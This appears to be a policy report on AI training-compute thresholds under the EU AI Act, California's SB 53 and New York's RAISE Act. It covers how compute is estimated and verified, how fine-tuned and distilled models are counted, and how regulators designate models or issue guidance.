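Providers should make their first estimate before the large training run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total throughout training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as development of the same model, even after release. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations before release could cross the threshold a year later if the provider added 1.5 × 10^24 in updates.

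SB 53 sets no permitted error for compute estimates, so a developer that wants to stay below 10^26 operations has to leave a safety margin. If actual compute can exceed its estimate by 30%, it should plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^25.

### Estimates by outsiders

California's legislature wants the total training compute to be externally verifiable. This could mean that researchers can estimate it from public information, that a company such as a cloud provider holds records of it, or that a regulator has the power to audit the developer. These checks differ greatly in accuracy.

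Few developers publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their model's final training run. Seven companies submitted information for the 2025 index, down from 14 the year before.

Epoch AI tries to fill the gap with its own estimates. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models, none of them from IBM or Writer. It could not rule out that another 22 were also above that level. For some models, Epoch AI knew the number of parameters and training tokens, so it could use the first formula. For GPT-4, it relied on reports about the hardware and the length of training. For Mistral Large, it estimated compute from the cost of training and the price of renting chips.

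When Epoch AI lacked more direct evidence of a model's training compute, it often inferred the figure from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI did not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on the compute they use for each answer.

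Epoch AI's database labels its training compute estimates by how uncertain they are. The true value should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. These ranges are narrow enough for studying trends over many years, but often too wide to settle whether a law covers a particular model.

For example, if an outsider estimates a model's compute at 8 × 10^25 and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. The model is certainly above the EU's threshold, but it may or may not be above California's. Similarly, Epoch AI estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

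### Has any model crossed 10^26?

Outsiders have disagreed about whether California's threshold covers any model. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer that the Washington think tank Brookings published after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, said that no current foundation model met the threshold. It put the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. But Epoch AI had reported in May 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 crossed it that February, and the Center for Data Innovation gives the same date.

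Epoch AI's case is much stronger. It estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 from the length of training, the available hardware and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. This outside estimate depends partly on what the company chose to reveal, but Grok 3 would fall below the 10^26 threshold only if the estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI also lists dozens of models above 10^25, so the threshold was at most ten times their training compute.

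The Brookings explainer gives no estimate for any model. It also says the law covered five to eight companies, which seems inconsistent with the claim that no model qualified. This may be because the explainer wrongly treats revenue above $500 million as enough on its own to bring a company under the law.

A register of covered models would have settled the matter, but SB 53 does not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports. A reader who trusted the explainer could have concluded that the law's duties for frontier models did not yet apply to anyone.

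### Records held by cloud providers

A company that rents out chips knows far more about how its customers use them than an outside researcher does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated cloud providers' billing records among those that governments could use now. These records show which chips a customer used, for how many hours and how the chips were connected. Providers could also add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a threshold.

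These records supply N, L and H in the hardware formula but not necessarily U, though they can still set an upper limit on training compute. The developer in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 90 days. Even at 100% utilization, those chips could have performed only 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the developer's cloud provider could confirm, without learning anything about the model, that the run stayed below 10^26. The same records could not show whether a run with twice as many chips stayed below 10^26, because its upper limit would be 1.6 × 10^26.

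Billing records do not directly show what a customer's chips were doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their training, and its accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

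The simple upper limit also fails when a developer splits the work among several providers, because each provider sees only its own part. Some of the largest developers own their data centers, so no cloud provider holds their records. Heim and Koessler's argument that third parties can verify compute is therefore strongest for companies that rent all their chips from one provider, and these are less likely to be the biggest developers.

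In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Such estimates can show whether a company had enough chips for a training run of a given size, but not how much of that capacity went into one model.

### Audits and meters

The Commission can legally require providers of general-purpose models to hand over information that outsiders lack, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the guidelines expect providers to document their assumptions, officials can check the arithmetic and ask why a provider left something out. Casper and colleagues' itemized reports would give auditors a similar starting point, as a company's financial accounts do.

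An auditor who works only from the developer's documents still depends on the developer's honesty. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the former US executive order all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. His review did not cover the state laws, but SB 53 has no such mechanism either.

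*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a developer with its own data center could misreport its training compute. The developer could claim that it used 20% of its compute for training and 80% for serving customers, when it had used the whole facility for one training run. The number of chips and their hours of use would be correct, but the reported training compute would be a fifth of the true amount. The developer could report a run of 2 × 10^26 operations as 4 × 10^25.

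Electricity meters provide a partial check. Large training runs draw high, steady power for long periods, and utilities already measure how much a site consumes. But power use alone cannot show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. Ansari found no published study of how often such a test would raise false alarms.

The most direct check would be a meter inside the chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and their readings can be tampered with. A secure version would need a protected processor that tracked the chip's work. It would also have to account for data from elsewhere, because a developer could do part of the training on unmetered chips and bring in the results as if they were ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled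 Guarantees* proposes a log that stores a digital fingerprint of all incoming data, which would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

Nobody has built a working version of such a meter, according to research that Ansari cites. He also cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have it.

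## Fine-tuned and distilled models

A developer that trains a model from scratch can count the computing operations it used. But many companies start from a model that someone else trained, so how these laws apply to them may depend on another company's records. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models.

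A downstream modifier is a company that changes another company's model, usually by fine-tuning it. It can plan and measure the compute it uses, but it often cannot find out how much the original developer used. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which did not disclose the training compute of its open Qwen models. Regulators trying to enforce a compute threshold would also lack this figure.

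The EU compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original model. California adds the two together, but its statute leaves some doubt about whether the modifier is responsible for the total.

### The EU's one-third rule

According to the AI Act's preamble, developers can modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. The Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes the new model's provider and so owes a provider's duties, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

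A company first has to establish that it is the one modifying the model. It is a downstream modifier only if it is separate from the original provider and not acting on that provider's behalf. Who is modifying the model can be unclear when a company fine-tunes it through the developer's online service, because the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers that control of the weights may be important.

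A developer who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same additional data takes more compute to train on in a larger model. If the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens and the modifier trains all of them on another d tokens, the modification exceeds a third when

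6 × P × d > (6 × P × D) ÷ 3, or d > D ÷ 3

Because the size of the model cancels out, a company doing ordinary fine-tuning only has to check whether it is using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the original developer used 18 trillion tokens, the limit is 6 trillion. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 million customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each uses 10 billion tokens, which is so far below the limit that it doesn't need exact figures.

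Exact figures matter more for large modifications, because the modifier has to divide one estimate by another. Suppose it estimates the original at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its own work at 2 × 10^25, which is 22% of the original. If each estimate could be wrong by 30% in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 41%.

The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it expected the number to grow. Smaller modifications can still matter because, as Casper and colleagues note, modest further development can substantially alter what a highly capable model can do. The Commission can respond to such cases because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model, and the one-third threshold is only an indication. That flexibility makes the rule less certain for developers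 who modify models. The Commission's published answers to common questions describe the threshold as if it were the whole test.

### When the original figure is missing

A modifier may use a substitute limit if it cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

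Using the substitute usually makes the rule stricter. Qwen-2.5 72B, a model with about 72 billion parameters, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. A modifier that knows this figure can use up to a third of it, or 2.6 × 10^24 operations, while the limit for one that can't work it out is about 80 times lower.

Even the lower limit leaves room for most fine-tuning. A company fine-tuning a model of that size would reach 3.3 × 10^22 operations at about 77 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as in the 10 million conversations. If the original model took at least 10^23 operations, a modifier that uses fewer than 3.3 × 10^22 is under the limit even if it doesn't know the original figure. The substitute limits thus give small modifiers a nearly fixed number to check against their own records.

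It is harder for larger modifiers to tell whether they must use the substitute, because the guidelines don't specify how accurate an estimate must be to replace it. The guidelines refer modifiers to the annex on counting compute, under which estimates should be accurate to within 30%. A company that could only estimate to within a factor of two would presumably have to use the substitute, but the Commission could make this explicit.

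### What a modifier owes in the EU

If the original model does not carry systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own changes. It has to document only the modification, including any new training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data used in the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

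These limits do not apply if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of duties, including evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. A modifier that wrongly believes the original model carries no systemic risk could therefore plan only for some extra paperwork when it also needs a safety team.

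The guidelines leave open who should notify the Commission when a model crosses 10^25 operations only because of a modification. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 31%. Under the annex, the compute used to train existing weights counts towards a model built on them, so the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25. That is enough for the presumption of systemic risk, but the modifier added less than a third of the original compute and so probably isn't the provider. The original provider did not make the modified model either. This gap can arise whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

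### Two definitions in SB 53

SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, has a threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." It does not require the same company to have done both, so a company could turn someone else's model into a frontier model by adding the last few percent of the operations needed to pass the threshold.

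The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. In ordinary English, a company that downloads a finished model has not used the computing power that another company used to train it.

Other parts of the law support this interpretation. The legislature told the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at developers who are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, explains that the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million that use "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

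The opposite view has some support, because the developer must have used as much computing power as would meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and that definition includes the original training run. The words about use and intention also serve to cover a developer whose training run is still in progress, so legislators may have written them without thinking about modifiers. The natural meaning of "has used" still seems the better guide, but a cautious lawyer could not call the question settled.

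New York copied California's definitions, so the same arguments apply there. Governor Hochul's signing terms, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), cover incident reports on a frontier model that an unaffiliated company has modified. They allow the original developer to explain in its report that it has limited knowledge of what happened. This implies that the original developer may still be reporting on the model after someone else has changed it, though the terms don't rule out duties for the modifier.

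Illinois's definition leaves out the words about use and intention, so modifiers have a weaker argument there. They would have to argue that fine-tuning a model is not the same as training it.

### Airbnb and Qwen

Curl worried that California's cumulative compute count could cover companies the law was not meant to target. For example, Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. Curl wrote that if Airbnb fine-tuned the model for customer service, it might technically qualify as a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

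For that to happen, the fine-tuned model's total training compute would have to exceed 10^26 operations. Suppose Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 72B on the 10 million conversations from the earlier example. This would add about 4.3 × 10^21 operations, and the total would still be less than a tenth of the threshold. A different base model could be much closer to the threshold or already above it, and Airbnb might have no way to tell.

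Airbnb would also have to count as having used that much computing power itself, and its own share in this example is about 23,000 times too small. Airbnb's best defense is the phrase "has used, or intends to use", which Curl does not discuss. Airbnb would be covered only if the base model was large enough and a court attributed Alibaba's computing to Airbnb.

If a court did so, the ruling would affect many companies besides Airbnb. SB 53 also places duties on smaller frontier developers, although Curl describes it as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A ten-person start-up that fine-tuned a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents, as would every other company that materially changed the same model.

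Curl also saw a problem with not counting the original model's compute. Companies such as Cursor (a coding tool), Harvey (legal software) and Character.AI (companion chatbots) could build on open models and offer capabilities close to the frontier with little oversight. The original developer would still have duties if it had used more than 10^26 operations, but those duties would not necessarily lead anyone to examine what the modifier had changed.

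### One model under both laws

In the EU, whether a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider can depend on whether it can learn or estimate how much compute was used to train the original. Suppose a company takes a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^25, so the company does not become a provider. If it could neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24, because the base model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its fine-tuning would then use about six times the limit, and it would take on the full set of duties.

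Under California's SB 53, the original developer's 9 × 10^25 operations and the modifying company's 2 × 10^25 add up to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the modifying company has made a frontier model. Because it used only a fifth of the threshold itself, it is a frontier developer only if the base model's compute counts as its own. If it doesn't, nobody has duties for this model under SB 53, since the original developer stayed below the threshold and never trained a frontier model.

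The table compares this case with three others. The base models in the first, second and fourth rows carry systemic risk in the EU.

| Base model + modification (operations) | EU, base compute known | EU, base compute unknown | California, only the modifier's compute counts | California, base compute counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Provider, full duties | Not covered | Covered |
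| 9 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 | Provider, full duties | Provider, full duties | Not covered | Covered |
| 7.9 × 10^24 + 4.3 × 10^21 | Not a provider | Not a provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 + 10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider | Not covered | Covered |

The difference in the last row has the largest practical effect. A modification that adds half a percent to a very large model's training compute has no consequences under the EU's indicative test, but it would make the modifier a frontier developer under the broad interpretation of SB 53.

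### Does a teacher model's compute count?

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a distilled model (the "student") need not contain any of its teacher's weights, so it is harder to call it a version of the teacher. The student can still come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training compute. Arnold and Bernardo list distillation among the developments that can make compute thresholds obsolete.

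Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and has 200 billion active parameters. Generating 2 trillion tokens with it takes 8 × 10^23 operations, and training a student model with 20 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 2.4 × 10^23. If the generated text is private, the EU's count for the student is about 10^24 operations, because the annex includes the compute used to generate the data but excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 2.01 × 10^26, nearly 200 times as much, which is a larger difference than any other counting choice makes in this example.

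Curl thinks California may need to count the teacher model's compute toward a distilled model's total, because otherwise models with frontier capabilities could fall outside the law. SB 53 probably doesn't count it now. Its cumulative clause covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a student model trained from scratch is a new model.

However, counting the teacher's full compute would also cover students that learned little from it. A developer could train a tiny phone model on the teacher's outputs, and the law would treat it as a frontier model even if it struggled to summarize an email. Lawmakers could exclude such models by requiring the student to have abilities similar to the teacher's, but then developers couldn't be sure whether a model was covered until after training it.

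The developer would also have to know how much compute went into training the teacher. This is easy if it trained the teacher itself. If it used another company's model, it might know no more than Airbnb knows about Qwen. It might not even know that its model had a teacher, because text collected from the web includes the outputs of many models.

Casper and colleagues would have a developer count a teacher model that it trained or paid for, but not one that others had released openly. They argue that the origins of open models are often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use an open model's abilities without further effort. A developer could apply this rule mostly from its own records, although it would still need estimates for teachers it pays to use. The rule would not cover a capable student model distilled from someone else's open model.

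In the EU, a small model that a provider distills from its own large model might share the large model's duties, because the Commission mentions distillation as one reason for treating a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Yet the annex leaves the large model's compute out of the count, and the guidelines don't reconcile the two approaches.

### New York's distillation clause

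New York's original RAISE Act covered some models distilled from frontier models, without counting the frontier models' own compute. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) summarizes the Act's definition of knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The distillation clause had a cost threshold of $5 million, which pays for about 9 × 10^24 operations at $2 an hour for a chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second. The clause could therefore cover models trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by the Act's main threshold.

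A developer would have struggled to apply this definition in advance. It could budget the cost but could not be sure how similar the student's abilities would be to the teacher's until it had trained and tested the student. The definition as summarized set no threshold for similarity. A developer using another company's teacher would also have needed to know whether the teacher had exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs.

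The act placed its duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, which limited how many companies the clause covered. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the cost thresholds narrowed which developers were in scope. A start-up whose only project was a $6 million distilled model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have extended the act to smaller models made by companies that were already covered for their large ones.

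Lawmakers probably dropped the clause in March 2026 because California had nothing like it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as following California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brings the two laws closer together and could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Governor Hochul had also objected that the original bill wasn't specific enough, and a test of "similar" capabilities was open to that criticism. The amendment simplified the rule but removed New York's only explicit way of covering a distilled model below 10^26 operations.

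### Possible fixes

California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, although Curl wrote that it could make them itself. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, so changing the definitions would require a new law.

The legislature could make a modifier responsible for the original model's compute as well as its own. This rule would be clear on paper and would ensure that someone had duties for the model at 1.1 × 10^26. But modifiers often wouldn't know the original model's compute, and a single open model above the threshold could make thousands of companies subject to the law after only small changes. This option provides the least advance certainty unless developers also have to disclose their compute.

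Regulators could count only the modifier's own compute. A company could then tell from its training plan whether it was covered, and an auditor could check the answer against the company's records. No plausible plan would bring Airbnb under the law. However, the rule would leave nobody responsible for some models above 10^26 operations, and it would miss small modifications with large effects. If California's courts read "has used" in its ordinary sense, this is already the law there. A one-sentence clarification would give modifiers certainty without a lawsuit.

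**Regulators can require original developers to disclose their compute.** In the EU, providers must record their computational resources in documentation for the AI Office, but the European Commission's list of what they must tell companies that build on their models doesn't mention compute. The list includes the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data, but not the amount. A modifier might therefore be unable to estimate the original model's compute with the standard formula, which requires both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Providers of open models without systemic risk may be exempt from both sets of documentation, although modifiers can obtain the weights of these models most easily.

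A compute figure with two significant figures would be enough for most modifiers, and providers of models with systemic risk already have to send one to the Commission. Some developers would regard the figure as a trade secret. They could publish a range instead, but a company adding 2 × 10^25 to a base model listed at 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 could not work out whether the total exceeded California's threshold. California would also have to apply the disclosure duty well below 10^26, because the developer of a base model at 9 × 10^25 is not a frontier developer. Disclosure would let modifiers apply a rule on whose compute counts, but the legislature would still have to choose that rule.

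**Lawmakers could cover only companies with an AI business.** Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a "substantial AI development business". This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The word "substantial" matters because a law limited to companies whose main business is AI might exclude Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. Curl admits that his test is also ambiguous. A bank with 300 machine-learning engineers could not easily tell whether its AI business was substantial, and outsiders would find it even harder. Lawmakers could replace the word with a spending figure, as in the Michigan bill that the Reason Foundation described, but companies would then have to decide which costs to include.

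**Regulators could set a separate threshold for modifications.** Casper and colleagues point to California's vetoed SB 1047, which had a second threshold for further development of a model that was already covered. The final version set it at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning. Without the cost condition, a developer modifying a model would need to know only how much compute it had used and whether the base model was covered to tell if it met the threshold. The original developer knows whether the base model was covered and could publish that without revealing how much compute it had used.

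This would give modifiers the best combination of clarity and coverage, because it would exempt minor fine-tuning but still apply to companies that substantially retrain a frontier model. It would not cover the company that added 2 × 10^25 operations to a base model at 9 × 10^25, since that base model was below the threshold. Lawmakers could close that gap by lowering the second threshold to, say, 10^25 and also applying it to modifications of base models somewhat below 10^26. They would then have to require the developers of those smaller models to disclose whether their models were above the new cutoff for base models.

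## Official answers before release: presumptions, guidance and rulings

Better definitions would settle many of these questions, but some developers will always be close enough to a threshold to want an official answer. Regulators can publish guidance for everyone or rule on one company's model. An answer is most useful if it comes before training, binds the officials who could later punish the developer, and can't be withdrawn retroactively. The EU has the most detailed procedure, but it only partly meets these conditions.

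### From presumption to decision

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the test is whether a general-purpose model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it.

Models below the threshold are not presumed to fall outside Article 51. Read literally, the article would cover a very efficient model that matched the best in the world with only 8 × 10^24 operations, even if the European Commission had made no decision about it. The Commission's guidelines limit the practical effect for now by explaining that only compute figures can trigger the duty to notify.

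Under Article 52, a provider notifying the Commission that its model meets or will meet the threshold can contest the presumption by including arguments that the model "exceptionally" carries no systemic risk. It can do this before training starts.

The provider has to prove its case, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before training, it has no test results, but it can submit forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from smaller models. It can't rely on safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission will treat them as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

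Since the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, the presumption gets easier to rebut as those models improve. A provider planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a better case in December 2026 than it would have had in August 2025. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption would be harder to rebut for a run of 9 × 10^25.

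Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the Commission a deadline for answering, and submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission two weeks before starting a 90-day training run that will use 2 × 10^25 operations. At a steady pace, the model passes 10^25 on day 45 of the run, so the Commission has 59 days to answer before the model is classified as carrying systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments on day 150, the provider will have had the extra duties for 105 days. If it rejects them, the duties apply from day 45, whenever the decision comes.

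It is also unclear which of those duties a provider can have before release. The AI Office had said it would clarify how the rules apply during development, but the law firm Orrick reports in *EU Commission* (2025) that it found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, the provider gets a draft of the decision, access to its file and a chance to respond. If the arguments succeed, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially or its information turns out to have been wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds, so a successful decision covers only the facts the provider described.

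### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP using the factors in Annex XIII. It says in its published answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer of an agent trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has more reason to expect designation than the developer of a simple chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

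Designation under these criteria applies only from the day the Commission informs the provider. This protects the provider from penalties for the period before that, but Article 52 includes no time to prepare. If a provider was above the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, however, its duties run from the day the model qualified, and the Commission can fine it.

After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII if it has reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, this procedure is only for models that the Commission has designated. The Act provides no similar review for a model that was covered because of its compute and has since fallen far behind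 the best models.

Because of this power, staying below 10^25 FLOP doesn't guarantee that a developer is exempt. Developers can't get that assurance by asking, either. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that providers should submit through its secure platform, including notifications, requests for reassessment and incident reports, but not requests to confirm that a model isn't covered.

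The Commission could reduce the uncertainty without giving up its power to designate models. It could announce that it would designate models below a lower figure, say 10^24, only in an emergency, and it could give designated providers a few months to comply unless the danger was urgent. Small developers would then have a nearly fixed threshold to rely on, and developers with models between the two figures would know to prepare.

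### A list that nobody seems to have seen

There appears to be no public record of the Commission designating a model or accepting a provider's rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list.

The AI Office seems to have its own view of which providers are covered. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

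A public list would be especially useful to companies that modify other developers' models, because their duties depend heavily on whether the original model carries systemic risk. It would also show whether providers can rebut the presumption in practice. If the Commission had accepted rebuttals for three models slightly above the threshold, the next provider could compare its model with those. The Commission could publish the names and short reasons without revealing anyone's exact compute.

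### How courts review a designation

US courts have not reviewed the designation of an AI model, but *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) is a useful comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the council and let it designate financial companies whose failure could threaten the whole economy. The council used numerical thresholds, including $50 billion in assets, to select companies for review, and then decided case by case. It designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014.

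A federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, canceled the designation 15 months later. The council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed distress and considered only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. Collyer also faulted the council for not estimating the losses that MetLife's failure would cause others and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

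In the United States, an AI regulator's own guidance could therefore limit what it can do, even if the guidance isn't binding. The regulator could change its criteria, but it would have to say so and give reasons. The case has limited authority, however, because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

European courts have given the Commission more discretion. The closest precedents come from the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that online platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with special duties. Its wording on rebutting that presumption is very similar to the AI Act's. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its gatekeeper designation, arguing that its high market value came mostly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued.

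Other companies did persuade the Commission, which accepted in September 2023 that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should not be covered even though they met the thresholds. The Digital Markets Act also gives the Commission 45 working days to decide on a designation once it has complete information. Lawmakers could add the same deadline to the AI Act.

Courts are better at correcting a regulator's methods than at helping a particular developer in time. MetLife waited 15 months, in which a company could train and replace a model, and even eight months is long compared with a training run.

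### Guidelines 15 days before the deadline

The AI Office consulted on a draft of its guidelines between April 22 and May 22, 2025, and expected to publish the final version in May or June. The Commission published it on July 18, fifteen days before the duties for model providers began.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) presumed that a model that could generate text or images was general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 FLOP. In July the Commission raised the threshold to 10^23. A company that had trained a text model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP might have spent the spring preparing its documentation, only for the model to fall below the new threshold. The Commission explained that some of the smaller models behind the original figure came from universities and research nonprofits, and were not typical of what the Act should cover.

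The Commission also made the test less firm. Its draft had a rebuttable presumption in both directions, so a text model below 10^22 was presumed not to be general-purpose. The final version calls the threshold an "indicative criterion" and, as Orrick noted, drops the presumptions. A developer below the threshold now has a strong hint that its model is not general-purpose, but no presumption in its favor.

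The final version in July was less favourable to some developers than the April draft. The draft said that a model trained only on computer code might fall outside the rules because it was too narrow. The final version counts code as text and omits that example. It also extends the presumption that a model is general-purpose to models that generate speech.

The draft set fixed limits for companies that modify models, while the final version sets the threshold at a third of the original model's compute. A company could have used its own records to check whether it exceeded the fixed limits. Orrick's comparison wrongly describes the threshold as unchanged, so a company that relied on the comparison could have planned around the wrong number.

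The late publication mattered less because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also invited companies that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office. But a developer deciding in May 2025 whether to start a training run had only the draft, parts of which changed before the run could finish.

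### How far developers can rely on guidance

The guidelines don't bind providers or courts. The Commission says only the European Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and each case will still need its own assessment. It also reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. But it promises to base its enforcement on them, which matters because no other authority can enforce these duties.

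EU law gives that promise some legal force. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules for how it will act. If it departs from them without good reason, it may violate the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A developer that carefully followed the guidelines would therefore have a good defense if the Commission tried to fine it for doing so.

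The defense would not change what the Act means. If the guidelines indicate that a speech model is outside the rules and the Court later decides that it is general-purpose, the developer would probably escape a fine for past noncompliance but would have to comply from then on. The guidelines would not help in a lawsuit under another law, because the Commission limits them to the AI Act.

The Commission does not seem to have revised its July 2025 guidelines, which were still the only version on its publication page in May 2026. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 52.

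Developers have had more to lose from misreading the rules since the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In his view, the August requests show that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases.

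### Tax rulings, no-action letters and export classifications

Other regulators answer questions about a single company's plans. Before carrying out a transaction, a US taxpayer can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling on how the law applies to it. The taxpayer describes the facts under penalty of perjury and pays a fee, which was normally $38,000 in 2024. The answer usually takes months. The IRS won't rule on hypothetical situations or choose between alternative plans.

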